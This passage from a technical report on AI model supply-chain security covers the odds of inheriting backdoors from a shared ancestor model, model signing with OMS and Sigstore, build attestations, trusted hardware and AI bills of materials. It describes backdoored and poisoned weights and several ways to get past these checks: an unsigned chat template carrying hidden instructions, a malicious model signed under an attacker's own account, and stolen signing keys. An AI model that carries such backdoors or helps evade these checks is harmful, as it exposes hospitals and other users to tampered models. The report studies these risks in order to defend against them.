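Nobody knows the right value of *p*, and the rates in earlier sections span several orders of magnitude. Düzgün's scan found five malicious models among 3.27 million. At that rate, a firm that picked 30 models at random would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting one, counting only the kinds of tampering the scan could detect. Koi found that 12% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious. Someone who installed ten at random at the time would have had a 72% chance of getting at least one. People do not choose components at random, and a firm that sticks to well-known publishers probably faces a lower risk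 than either average suggests.

The formula also assumes that the components fail independently, which is wrong when they share an ancestor. Suppose a firm uses 30 models that all descend from Tern, Tern has a 1% chance of carrying a lasting backdoor, and nobody has tampered with the models since. The chance that the firm has at least one bad model is then 1%, compared with 26% if the models failed independently, but if one is bad, all 30 are. The expected number of bad models is 0.3 in both cases.

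This matters most when people use one model to guard against another's mistakes. A hospital might have a second model check WardNote's summaries. If each model has a 1% chance of carrying a backdoor and the risks are independent, the chance that both do is 0.01%. If both inherited their only risk from Tern, that chance is 1%, a hundred times higher. The hospital cannot tell which figure applies unless it knows what both models were built from.

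Most real systems combine the two kinds of risk. If a shared ancestor is bad with probability *q*, and each component has a further independent risk *p* of its own, the chance of at least one problem is

1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With both risks at 1% and 30 components, the chance that something is wrong is about 27%, barely more than before. But the ancestor adds a 1% chance that everything is wrong at once. Organisations can share this risk too. Hospitals that buy different products are all exposed if the products contain models derived from Tern or load the same software library, even though the hospitals may think they have spread their risk.

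### How many descendants a search would find

Suppose the company discovers a defect in Tern and wants to warn everyone who built on it. Tern has 10 children, each with 10 children of its own, which makes 110 descendants. Suppose also that 30% of the models declare their parent, independently of one another.

On average, the company will find 3 of the 10 children. It can find a grandchild only if the grandchild names its parent and that parent names Tern. The chance of both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so it will find 9 of the 100 grandchildren. In total, it will find 12 of 110 descendants, or 11%. The share shrinks with each further generation, and the company will find only 27 of 1,000 great-grandchildren.

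The share of descendants the company finds rises faster than the declaration rate. At a 60% rate, the company would find 6 children and 36 grandchildren, or 38% of the total. At 90%, it would find 82%.

The 30% is only a rough guide. It is close to Jewitt and colleagues' figure for all models on Hugging Face, but that figure includes original models, so the share of derived models that declare their origin is probably higher. But people who want to hide a model's origin will not declare it. Declaration rates may also vary between model families, because a tool that leaves the field empty will do so for everyone who uses it. A search could then find nearly all of one family and almost none of another.

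Of the 100 grandchildren, 30 list a parent, and 21 of those list one of the 7 children that do not mention Tern. Each time the company identifies one of these 7 by other means, it will therefore also find about 3 grandchildren. It could do so by comparing the models' answers, since derived models keep measurable traits of their parents. Such a test distinguished related from unrelated models well across 770 pairs in *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026).

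A descendant may not have the defect. Fine-tuning may have removed it, or quantising may have made it worse, so the company would still have to test each model on its list or ask the model's publisher to do so.

### Whether attackers actually use model weights

So far, most known attackers have chosen easier targets. In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, Jaushin Lee, chief executive of Zentera Systems, says that most active incidents hit developers' everyday tools and open-source package repositories. He says manipulated weights appear mainly in security research and conference demonstrations. Lee gives no counts, and his company sells security products.

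The incidents in earlier sections support his view. Even the attackers who published models relied on scripts, chat templates and hidden programs, and none is known to have trained harmful behaviour into the weights.

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue the opposite, that attackers already exploit the supply chain of open models. They cite malware on model hubs, models that impersonate those of well-known organisations, and 1,681 Hugging Face access tokens that researchers found exposed. They also cite an October 2024 report that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had dismissed an intern for interfering with a training run.

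These examples show that attackers target model hubs, but they are weaker evidence of attacks on model weights. The malware was malicious code distributed through a hub, not tampered weights. The exposed tokens would have let an attacker replace other people's models, but they do not show that anyone did. Meiklejohn and colleagues also mention models that spread misinformation on chosen topics, but researchers had uploaded those. The ByteDance case comes closest to such an attack because someone did tamper with training, but it involved an insider at one company, not a poisoned model that other people went on to use. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge the reasonable opposing view that these are not the most urgent problems facing open models and that it is too early to deploy remedies.

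The lack of known cases is weaker evidence for weights than it would be for packages. LiteLLM's malware was discovered because it crashed a computer. A backdoor in a model's weights might give no sign until somebody used the trigger, and the victim might then see only one strange answer. The number of undetected attacks is therefore uncertain, but it could be zero, so the difficulty of detecting them is no reason to assume that many poisoned models are in use.

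Attackers also have a practical reason to prefer packages. Stolen passwords are valuable as soon as the malware sends them. A backdoor in weights is useful only if somebody deploys the model, the behaviour survives any later changes, and the attacker can get the trigger into the model's input. Such a backdoor is more attractive when the model controls an agent that can send email or run commands, because the attacker can then trigger those actions. Lee himself warns against assuming that such attacks will stay theoretical.

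A firm with a limited budget has good reason to secure its packages and plugins before it searches for backdoors in weights. It would still want to know where its models came from, because models can inherit faults even when nobody has attacked them. If the company found that Tern sometimes misread drug doses, the university, the hobbyist and the hospital would all need to know.

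## Signing models and datasets

A warning from the company about a fault in Tern helps only people who can tell that the model on their disk is Tern. A signature from the company would let users check. But a model usually arrives as a folder containing weights, settings, a tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads) and often a chat template, and a change to any of these can change how the model behaves.

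Older signing methods handle folders of model files badly, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). If a publisher signs each file separately, someone can combine the weights of one release with the settings of another, and every signature will still be valid. If the publisher signs the whole folder as one block, a user who needs only part of it must download and check all of it.

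The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) avoids both problems because the publisher signs a list of the files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed it with Google, NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and others. OMS works with any model format, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

### How OMS works

The publisher runs a signing tool on the folder, and the tool goes through six steps:

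1. It computes a hash of each file, for example with SHA-256.
2. It lists each file's path beside its hash. This list is the manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into canonical form, which is a fixed way of ordering and writing the entries. A signature covers exact bytes, so the same folder must always produce the same text.
4. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. The statement has a list of subjects (the files and their hashes) and room for further facts about them.
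5. It wraps the statement in a signing envelope, a simple format that keeps a text and its signature together, and signs it.
6. It adds whatever a verifier will need, such as a certificate, and saves the result beside the model, usually as *model.sig*.

The Coalition for Secure AI prefers a separate signature file because storing signatures inside models would mean adapting every model format.

To verify the model, a user first checks the signature and the signer's identity. The tool then extracts the manifest, hashes the files on the user's disk and compares the results with the manifest. The model passes only if everything matches. Red Hat's *rh model signing*, the guide to one version of the tool, notes that signing works with default settings but verification has no sensible defaults. The user has to specify whose signature to expect.

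### Hashing large models in parts

A program that computes an ordinary SHA-256 hash must read the file from beginning to end, so it can't share the work among several processors. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore cut each large file into chunks *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, of 1 GB by default. Their tool hashes the chunks in parallel and then hashes the list of results:

H(H(*C*₁) ‖ H(*C*₂) ‖ … ‖ H(*C*ₙ)),

where ‖ means joining end to end. If one byte changes, the hash of its chunk changes, and so does the final hash. The verifier must use the same chunk size as the signer, since a different size gives a different result for the same file.

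They timed the method on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory:

| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash and sign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 GB | 1.5 seconds |
| Gemma 7B | 48 GB | 2.2 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 GB | 168 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 1,941 seconds (32 minutes) |

The time jumps between the second and third rows because the larger models no longer fit in the server's memory, and reading from disk is slow. Hashing takes almost all the time on large models, and the signature itself adds less than a second. Verification requires the same hashing plus about 6 milliseconds. All the test machines were servers, so the hobbyist's computer would probably take longer.

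*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing a model on the GPUs that run it and arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree, where each hash combines the ones below it, up to a single root. When one part of the model changes, the program recomputes only the hashes from that part up to the root. This saves little after ordinary fine-tuning, which can change weights throughout the model.

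### Long-lived keys and Sigstore

OMS lets publishers choose how to sign. A company can create one private key and use it for years, which makes verification simple because users need only one public key or certificate. But anyone who steals the private key can sign as the company until users stop trusting that key. The company must guard the key, replace it if it leaks and tell users about the change.

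Sigstore, an open-source signing system, replaces the long-lived key with a login:

1. The publisher's computer creates a new pair of keys.
2. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub, which vouches for the account.
3. Sigstore's certification authority issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. It typically expires after 10 minutes.
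4. The publisher signs the model, then sends the signature, the certificate and the hash to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Rekor accepts new entries but does not let anyone alter old ones.
5. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in the log. The publisher no longer needs the private key.

The log is also a Merkle tree. In a log with four entries, whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄, the root is

H(H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)).

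To prove that the log contains the third entry, Rekor supplies *h*₄ and H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂). The verifier combines these with *h*₃ and checks that the result matches the log's published root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes.

Users can still verify the model years later. The log entry records when the publisher signed, and the verifier checks that the certificate was valid at that time.

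The log also makes misuse visible. If a thief uses the company's account to sign a malicious version of Tern, users' software will require proof that the signature is in the log, so the thief has to leave a public entry. The company can find that entry only if it checks the log. Red Hat advises signers to watch the log for their own identity and says that Sigstore is still developing a tool for this.

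Google overstates the log's effect when it claims that "any user would get the exact same model". The company could sign two versions of Tern, log both and send one of them only to the hospital, and both would pass verification. Anyone who compared the log entries could discover the second version, but the log would not prevent the company from delivering it.

### A model with three files

Suppose that Tern consists of three files and the company signs this manifest, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

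| File | Hash in the signed manifest |
|---|---|
| *config.json* | 3f9a |
| *tokenizer.json* | b21c |
| *model.safetensors* | 77e0 |

Suppose an attacker changes one byte of *model.safetensors*, and the file's hash becomes c40d. The signature on the manifest is still valid, but the file no longer matches its entry, so verification fails. If the attacker also writes c40d into the manifest, the file will match its entry, but verification will still fail because the signature is no longer valid.

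The attacker could instead leave all three files alone and add a fourth, a chat template with hidden instructions. Every hash in the manifest would still match, so verification would fail only because the folder contains a file the manifest does not list. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which applies OMS to agent skills, says that strict verification should fail in this case. But the tool has an option to ignore unsigned files, and a user who switches it on would accept the template.

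Signing only a model's weights leaves the rest of the release unverified. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that relies on templates outside the signed part of a release. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that this is rare on open hubs.

In the most difficult case, the attacker forges nothing. He trains a malicious model, names it Tern, builds a correct manifest and signs it through Sigstore with his own account, *tern-models@example.com*. The signature is valid, all the hashes match and the public log contains the entry. A user who checks only for a valid signature will accept the model.

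The user can catch the attacker only with a policy that names the expected signer. The firm behind WardNote might accept Tern only with a signature from *release@tern.example*, authenticated by Google. The attacker's signature comes from a different account, so the policy rejects it. The policy has to name the identity provider as well as the account, because another provider might vouch for the same name on weaker evidence. IBM, for example, signs its Granite models through Sigstore, and IBM's *Signature verification* lists *Granite.Preview@ibm.com*, authenticated by IBM's own provider, as the expected identity.

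A policy's reliability depends on where the firm gets the expected name. If the firm copies it from the attacker's model card, the malicious model will pass. The firm should get the name from the model's publisher by a separate route, such as a contract, and save it. Certificates should also come by a separate route. NVIDIA tells users to download its certificate from its own servers, so an intruder who controlled both the catalogue and the download address could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A user with an older copy of the certificate could notice the change.

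Policies can include rules unrelated to signatures, such as the Coalition's example of a ban on models in pickle format, whoever signed them. They can also specify accepted signers more narrowly than by person or company. When an automated workflow signs a model, the certificate can identify the workflow and its code repository, and the firm can refuse signatures from any other workflow or repository.

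### Signatures on fine-tuned and quantised models

The university's signature fails on Tern-Med-Q4, as it would on any altered copy, so a verifier can't tell honest quantising from tampering. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this gap between signed models and the quantised copies people use.

Chained signatures would link the two. The tool can compute a root hash, a single hash for the whole manifest, which identifies one exact release. Let *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ be the root hashes of Tern, Tern-Med and Tern-Med-Q4. The three publishers would then sign:

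- The company: "this model is *r*₁".
- The university: "this model is *r*₂, and I made it from *r*₁".
- The hobbyist: "this model is *r*₃, and I made it from *r*₂".

The software firm would compute *r*₃ from its own file and follow the statements back to *r*₁, deciding at each step whose signature to accept. It would not have to download Tern or Tern-Med, because the statements contain only hashes.

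The hobbyist could still quantise a poisoned model and claim that its parent was *r*₂, and all three signatures would be valid. To test the claim, somebody would have to repeat the quantising or compare the two models' weights. Each publisher would also have to hash and sign again after every change, even a minor repair.

OMS does not yet provide such chains in a standard form. Maruseac and colleagues describe a section for extra facts as future work, and the Coalition says later releases of the signing library are intended to include signed provenance claims.

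The Coalition sorts organisations' progress into three maturity levels:

1. *Basic artifact integrity.* The publisher signs each model as a closed set of files and ties it to its own identity.
2. *Signature chaining and lineage.* Signatures also link a model to its parents and other dependencies.
3. *Structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration.* Publishers sign detailed, machine-readable facts about how they developed the model, and users' systems check these facts against their own rules automatically.

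The signatures that NVIDIA and IBM offer are at the first level. Publishers in the same chain can also be at different levels. If the company reaches the third level but the university stays at the first, the firm can confirm who published Tern-Med but can't trace it back to Tern. The Coalition wants tools to fall back to whatever checks are still possible. A firm that allows this should record which checks the tool skipped, or its staff may believe they have verified the whole chain.

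### Signing datasets

The non-profit can sign Commonpage the way the company signs Tern, with a manifest of its files. The company could then detect anything added to its copy after publication. But the signature would also cover any poisoned pages that the crawler collected before the non-profit signed the release.

If a dataset consists of web addresses, a signature on the list protects the images only if the list also includes their hashes.

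The main technical difficulty is size. *Sentry* (2025) proposes a way to authenticate both datasets and models, and concentrates on computing hashes quickly. In practice, dataset signing is less developed than model signing. Maruseac and colleagues say that an OMS signature can cover datasets, but when Google announced the first stable version of the signing library, it described extending signing to datasets as a future goal. Even a signed dataset would not show that the company trained Tern on it, because the signature does not cover the training process.

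### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge. One of them is NVIDIA's copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature confirms that users have the files NVIDIA published, but users have to trust NVIDIA that those files match Meta's originals. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so files tampered with earlier inside the company would still get a valid signature.

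Other large companies have done less. IBM calls its signatures on Granite an experimental feature. Google helped write the signing library, recommends Sigstore as the default method and plans to build the library into the upload process of model hubs, but its announcement does not mention signatures on Google's own open models. One of the three leaders of the Coalition group that wrote the signing guidance came from the model developer Cohere, but that does not show that Cohere signs its models. The guidance's only case study is of NVIDIA.

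Hugging Face supports a different kind of signature, which publishers add to their commits with GPG, a long-established program that uses long-lived keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite two studies, from 2023 and 2024, which found that fewer than 2% of models on the hub used it. These signatures are also awkward to check. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, an exchange on the hub's forum, a user pointed out that Hugging Face did not publish its users' keys in a common place. The standard Git command could therefore fail to confirm a signature that the website showed as verified.

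The 2% is the best measured share available, but it predates OMS, and nobody appears to have published a count of OMS signatures. A publisher can upload a *model.sig* file like any other file, so OMS signatures need no special support from the hub. OpenSSF wants hubs to go further by signing each model at upload with the uploader's account identity and displaying the result. This was still a goal, and Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reported that many repositories gave limited cryptographic assurance of a model's origin.

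When few models are signed, the existing signatures are also less useful. If the software firm refuses all unsigned models, it can use very few of those on the hub, but if it accepts them, an attacker can upload a malicious model without a signature. A practical compromise is to require signatures from publishers known to sign, such as NVIDIA, and to review other models by different means.

### Whether users verify

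Nobody seems to have measured how many users check model signatures. The number may be low, judging by the procedure for NVIDIA's NIM, software that runs models in containers. NIM checks the hashes of downloaded files automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes signature checking as a separate task. The user has to find a 64-character profile identifier, look up the matching version in the container's files, download the model, the signature and the certificate, and run the signing tool.

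Sigstore saves publishers some of this work because they no longer have to manage keys, but users must now know which account and provider to expect. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026), a study of five identity-based signing systems, concludes that this approach moves usability problems rather than solving them. The software is also still young. Google called version 1.0 of the signing library stable, but Sigstore classifies the later *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) as alpha, a label for early versions.

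### Evidence from software packages

Software developers have had signing tools for much longer, and their experience suggests that rules and defaults matter more than the availability of tools. Maven Central, a registry for Java packages, requires a signature on every package. PyPI made signatures optional, and few publishers used them. Many of the uploaded signatures could not be checked, and PyPI removed the feature in 2023.

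Commits show a similar pattern. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 869,437 commits and found correct signatures on 33% of them. Among the 399,520 commits that actual users pushed, the share was 9.65%. Much of the difference probably comes from signatures that GitHub adds automatically. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) covered 5.87 billion commits and found signatures on 17.59%. Sigstore and similar certificates accounted for 0.02% of the signed commits, though most of the collection's history predates Sigstore.

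If models follow the same pattern, automatic signing by hubs would raise the share faster than appeals to publishers, but each signature would prove less. Registries that sign every upload protect users against a tampered mirror, as Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, but a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. A hub that relied on an account login to decide what to sign would have the same weakness. If it used the account name as the signer's identity, a stranger who took over the abandoned name "nightheron" could also sign as the hobbyist. The hub could prevent that by including a permanent account number in the identity.

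Linux distributions use a stronger approach. Debian, for instance, accepts source code from a vetted group of packagers, builds the packages on its own machines and signs the result. A hub could hardly do the same for millions of models, since it would have to repeat their training.

Automatic signing would not make users verify signatures. ONNX, a project that maintains a common format for models, publishes Sigstore attestations with its releases on PyPI. To check one, a user must install a separate program and name the repository that should have produced the file.

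### Stolen keys and revocation

A signature made with a stolen long-lived key looks exactly like the owner's. The company can make theft harder by keeping the key in a hardware device, which the OMS tool supports, but theft is still possible. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a system that releases encrypted weights only to approved machines. Researchers have documented physical attacks on the kind of chips these machines use, and a signature made with an extracted key is still valid.

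If a signing key leaks, the company must revoke the key's certificate by announcing that users should no longer accept it, and the announcement has to reach every verifier. Without a trustworthy date on each signature, users can't tell whether the company signed a model before the leak or a thief signed it afterwards, so they may have to reject every model signed with that key.

Sigstore largely avoids this problem because its certificates expire within minutes and the log records when each signature was made. Attackers' main target then becomes the publisher's account or automated workflow. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the intruder signed malware through the project's own release process, so a policy that checked for the expected workflow would have accepted it.

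Short-lived certificates do not help the company withdraw a model. If the company discovers that Tern misreads drug doses, the model's signature remains valid because the company did sign those files. The company has to publish the hash of the faulty release, and users have to add that hash to a list of models they refuse.

### Honest signatures on bad models

A publisher can sign a harmful model in good faith. Google argues for signing on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If someone has, the company will sign the poisoned model and every user will verify it successfully. NVIDIA therefore advises scanning and reviewing an agent skill before signing it, and says that a signature does not prove a skill is safe.

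Proponents reply that signing has a narrower purpose. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) responds to sceptics who ask what a signature adds to encrypted downloads and pinned hashes. It concedes that on an ordinary day a signature adds almost nothing visible. But a pinned hash shows only that a file has not changed since the user pinned it, not that it was the right file to begin with. If an attacker swaps the file on a mirror, a client that checks signatures will not install the replacement.

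Signing works well for a user's first download, where pinning is weakest. It lets the user check that the expected publisher signed the file. To judge whether the file is any good, the user still depends on tests by the publisher or someone else.

### The cost to small publishers

Meiklejohn and colleagues name cost as one of the main objections to securing models in this way, but their timings largely answer that objection for computing costs. Their fastest server took 69 minutes to save a 1 TB file and 13 more to hash it. Most hobbyists publish much smaller files, and with Sigstore they don't have to manage keys.

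Sigstore's public log permanently records the identity behind each signature, so a hobbyist who publishes under a username might reveal a personal email address by signing. To avoid this, they could sign with a separate account or a bare key, but with a bare key they would have to give users the public key by some trustworthy route.

A small publisher also gains less from signing. NVIDIA's signature is useful because people already know NVIDIA, whereas the hospital has never heard of "nightheron". A signature from "nightheron" can still show that the same account signed this month's repair and last year's model. But if large buyers begin to accept only signers they recognise, the hobbyist may lose users even with a valid signature. The Coalition says that publishers with good security practices may gain market share, and presents this as a benefit. It lets each consumer choose which identities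 to trust, so a newcomer could still build a reputation over several releases if some users are willing to try an unknown signer first.

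## Signed production records and bills of materials

The university's signature on Tern-Med shows who published the model and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show whether the university started from Tern or whether hospital letters were the only text it added. To find out, a buyer needs a record of the fine-tuning run, signed by somebody who could see what happened. Software developers call such a record a build attestation, after the build that turns source code into a finished program. For a model, the training run takes the place of the build.

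### The parts of a build attestation

Developers often combine two formats. The in-toto statement, which OMS also uses, provides the outer form. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF project, specifies which facts to record. For the run that produced Tern-Med, the attestation might contain:

| Part | Entry for Tern-Med |
|---|---|
| Subject: what came out | The release with root hash *r*₂ |
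| Inputs: what went in | Tern, with root hash *r*₁; the hospital letters, with hash *d*; one version of the training script |
| Process: what ran | A fine-tuning workflow, with three passes over the letters and a stated learning rate |
| Builder: who ran it | A hosted training service |

In a chain of signatures, the university would state only that it made *r*₂ from *r*₁. The attestation also records the other inputs, the process and the builder, which need not be the publisher. If the builder is a service that only rents out machines, it has less reason than the university to misreport the run.

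A real training run has many more details worth recording. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists the datasets and how the trainer sampled from them, the code, the software environment, the settings and random seeds, the type of processor, and the timestamped logs. It suggests recording some of these, such as the settings, only as hashes. A company could then keep its settings private and still prove to an auditor later what they were.

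In-toto also lets buyers specify in advance who may carry out each step and in what order, as Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller explain in *Atlas* (2025). The software firm could, for example, accept Tern-Med-Q4 only if the university did the fine-tuning before anyone quantised the model.

### The SLSA levels

Anyone can write a false attestation, so SLSA grades how hard that would be. Its build levels would apply to the fine-tuning run as follows:

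- *Level 1.* The university publishes a record of the run. The record may be unsigned, and a researcher could have typed it by hand.
- *Level 2.* A hosted service runs the job, then writes and signs the record itself. The researcher can't edit the record without breaking the signature.
- *Level 3.* The service also isolates runs from one another and keeps its signing key away from the code that users submit. A malicious training script therefore can't sign a false record.

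The hobbyist quantises Tern-Med on a home computer, so that step can't rise above Level 1, even if the university's run reached Level 3.

Even at Level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort to list all inputs. If the university's script downloaded a second dataset halfway through the run, an honest service might not list it. The listed inputs may also be the wrong ones. In LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, the container image's build records correctly listed a lookalike repository as the source. This helped only users who compared the repository's name with the one they expected.

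Tan and colleagues say that SLSA largely overlooks questions specific to AI, such as where training data came from and how a model changes over time. Spoczynski and colleagues report that developers are beginning to use SLSA for fine-tuning.

### A training service that accepts no scripts

Listing every input is hard because a training script can do almost anything. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes an experimental platform that avoids this problem by not accepting scripts. Users submit a dataset, a model and settings through a restricted interface, and the platform runs one of its own approved training routines. It hashes all inputs and outputs, then signs an in-toto record of the run and a bill of materials. An attacker would have to find a flaw in the platform to add an unrecorded input.

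Producing the records took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The jobs were small and ran on a single computer with a consumer graphics card. The platform supports only classification and regression with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, so the university could not fine-tune a language model on it. Hashing a model the size of Tern would also take longer.

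Users have to trust the platform's operator. One key signs all the records, so anyone who stole it could sign false ones. The platform also depends on outside software that can be compromised. It checks its own containers with Trivy, the scanner that TeamPCP replaced with malicious versions in March 2026. The platform does not evaluate the data's content, so a correctly formatted dataset with poisoned examples passes every check, and the platform signs an accurate record of training on it.

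### Records from protected hardware

A dishonest operator could still sign a false record, but a trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces this risk. A TEE is an isolated area of a processor whose memory even the machine's administrator can't normally read or change. The hardware hashes the software that starts inside it and signs the hash, so a remote user can check which program ran.

Atlas, a design by Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel Labs, uses TEEs for every stage from preparing data to deploying a model. For the fine-tuning run, it would work like this:

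1. Atlas hashes Tern, the letters and the script, and checks them against their earlier records.
2. The training runs inside the TEE while Atlas records the settings and the changes to the weights.
3. Atlas hashes the finished Tern-Med and signs the whole record with a key generated in the TEE.
4. The record includes the hash of each input's own record, which links Tern-Med to Tern and Tern to Commonpage.
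5. An append-only log, built on Sigstore's Rekor, stores the record.

Spoczynski and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning BERT (a small language model from 2018) and a search-ranking model built on base models with about 2 billion weights. The protection added less than 8% to the training time, though they describe the measurements as preliminary. They also cite a separate system that fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 inside TEEs with an overhead of less than 10%.

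Atlas relies on the chips working as specified. Its threat model excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from measurements such as timing or power use. *AIBoMGen* notes a history of side-channel flaws in both of Intel's TEE technologies. Large models train mostly on GPUs, and in 2025 hardware support for attesting what a GPU had run was still incomplete. Atlas protected data passing between the main processor and the GPU, but full coverage would require GPUs with similar protection.

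The chip's manufacturer becomes a trust anchor too. For Atlas that is Intel, which also employs the people who designed it.

Two related designs cover less of the process. AICert, as *AIBoMGen* describes it, uses a security chip to tie together the settings, dataset hashes and final weights, but it works only inside one prepared fine-tuning environment. Laminator uses a TEE to sign statements about a model's properties, which could cover a benchmark score as well as the training, but other tools can't easily read its output format.

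### Proofs of training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check training without trusting the machine it ran on. The trainer gives a verifier the data in the order it was used, along with checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during the run). The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Rounding differences prevent an exact match, so the verifier has to accept a close one.

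They add a test that takes less computation. A model briefly fits the data it has just read better than other data, so each checkpoint should show this effect for the batches that supposedly came just before it. The trainer also has to commit to the random seed in advance, which would make it harder to tamper with the random draws in the way the attacker does in Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction.

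Most companies save checkpoints anyway, so the main burden falls on the verifier, who needs the entire dataset and enough computing power to repeat part of the run. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. Such checks would probably expose a company that had hidden half its training data, but they could easily miss 250 poisoned documents, which were enough for the attack that Souly and colleagues tested.

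A zero-knowledge proof would let the company keep the data secret. The company publishes a commitment, which is a value that fixes the dataset without revealing it. It also publishes a mathematical proof that the stated training steps turn that dataset into these weights. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built such a system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) and tested it on an image classifier with 10 million weights. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, regardless of how long the training had lasted.

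Generating the proof took 15 minutes per training step of 16 images. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take more than ten days to prove, for a model hundreds of times smaller than most language models. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions rather than trust in a chip or an operator. But it shows only that the model was trained on the committed data, and the hospital letters in that data could still be fake.

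### An individual draft for the whole chain

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a single format for records that run from a model's training data to each answer it gives. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. This is an individual draft by one author at the company CyberSecAI. It is not a standard, and the "Standards Track" label in its header describes what the author hopes it will become.

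The first version is dated 31 March 2026 and was set to expire on 2 October, so the proposal was still a work in progress in July 2026. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless their authors replace them.

The proposal includes signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantising, the deployment and each output. Every record after the first contains the hash of the previous record. To make the data record, the company would hash each document in Commonpage and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. It could later prove to a writer that a certain page was in the collection without revealing the other pages.

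The quantising record would fill a gap in the running example. The hobbyist would sign the hashes of Tern-Med, Tern-Med-Q4 and the quantising tool, along with figures for how much quantising changed each layer of the model. An unusually large change in one layer could be a sign of tampering. The figures would probably not reveal a backdoor that quantising activates, because the attacker plants it before quantising, and an ordinary tool then changes each layer by a normal amount.

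The output record could have helped Cursor's customers, since every answer would come with a signature covering the hash of the model that produced it. A dishonest provider could still sign the wrong hash. The draft has a field for evidence from protected hardware, which would make that harder.

Sharif describes the result as an "unbroken chain" that binds each output to the training data. But the verification procedure tests only whether the signatures are valid and the hashes match, not whether training on that data produced those weights. In the draft's sample data record, the issuer also states that all the documents are licensed, which readers have to trust.

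### Bills of materials for AI

An attestation describes one run, while a bill of materials lists the components of a whole system, with their versions, sources and licences. Software can search the list. If the company finds a fault in Tern, a hospital that has a bill for each of its products can look up which products contain Tern, provided the bills are complete.

Most software bills of materials use either SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, or CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes both as formal standards and explains that bills designed for ordinary software do not capture the full complexity of AI systems.

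SPDX 3.0 closes part of this gap with two profiles, or sets of extra fields. The AI profile has fields for a model's training, settings, performance, limitations and energy use. The dataset profile includes how the data was collected, its known biases and whether it contains sensitive personal information. The model and the dataset have separate entries, linked by a relationship such as "trained on". The 2021 ISO standard for SPDX describes an earlier version without these profiles.

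CycloneDX instead attaches a machine-readable model card to the model's entry, with fields for training parameters, datasets, performance and ethical considerations.

Developers have not settled on one format. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared the fields of its own scheme for AI security checks with those of CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0. It found minimal overlap with CycloneDX and chose SPDX as its first export format. Tan and colleagues use CycloneDX 1.6 for the facts that a publisher releases with a model.

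### Official guidance

*A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), outlines the approach of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) then listed the minimum contents for these bills in seven groups: the bill itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security measures and its performance.

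The bill of materials should list each model's name, identifier, version, producer, hash, licence and training properties. The model's description should cover its lineage, capabilities and known limitations. The bill can also record that one component derives from another. For datasets, the guidance calls for information on origin, possible biases and any personal or copyrighted material, according to IT-Administrator's *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme*.

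Some fields help readers judge the bill itself. The bill names its author separately from the model's producer, so readers can tell when an outsider compiled it. The "generation context" field shows whether the author wrote the bill before, during or after the build. A bill written during training can draw on the training run itself, whereas one compiled afterwards usually depends on whatever the publisher recorded.

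The guidance says its elements are not mandatory but notes that laws in some places may already require some of them. IT-Administrator, however, writes that the agencies want binding answers from manufacturers.

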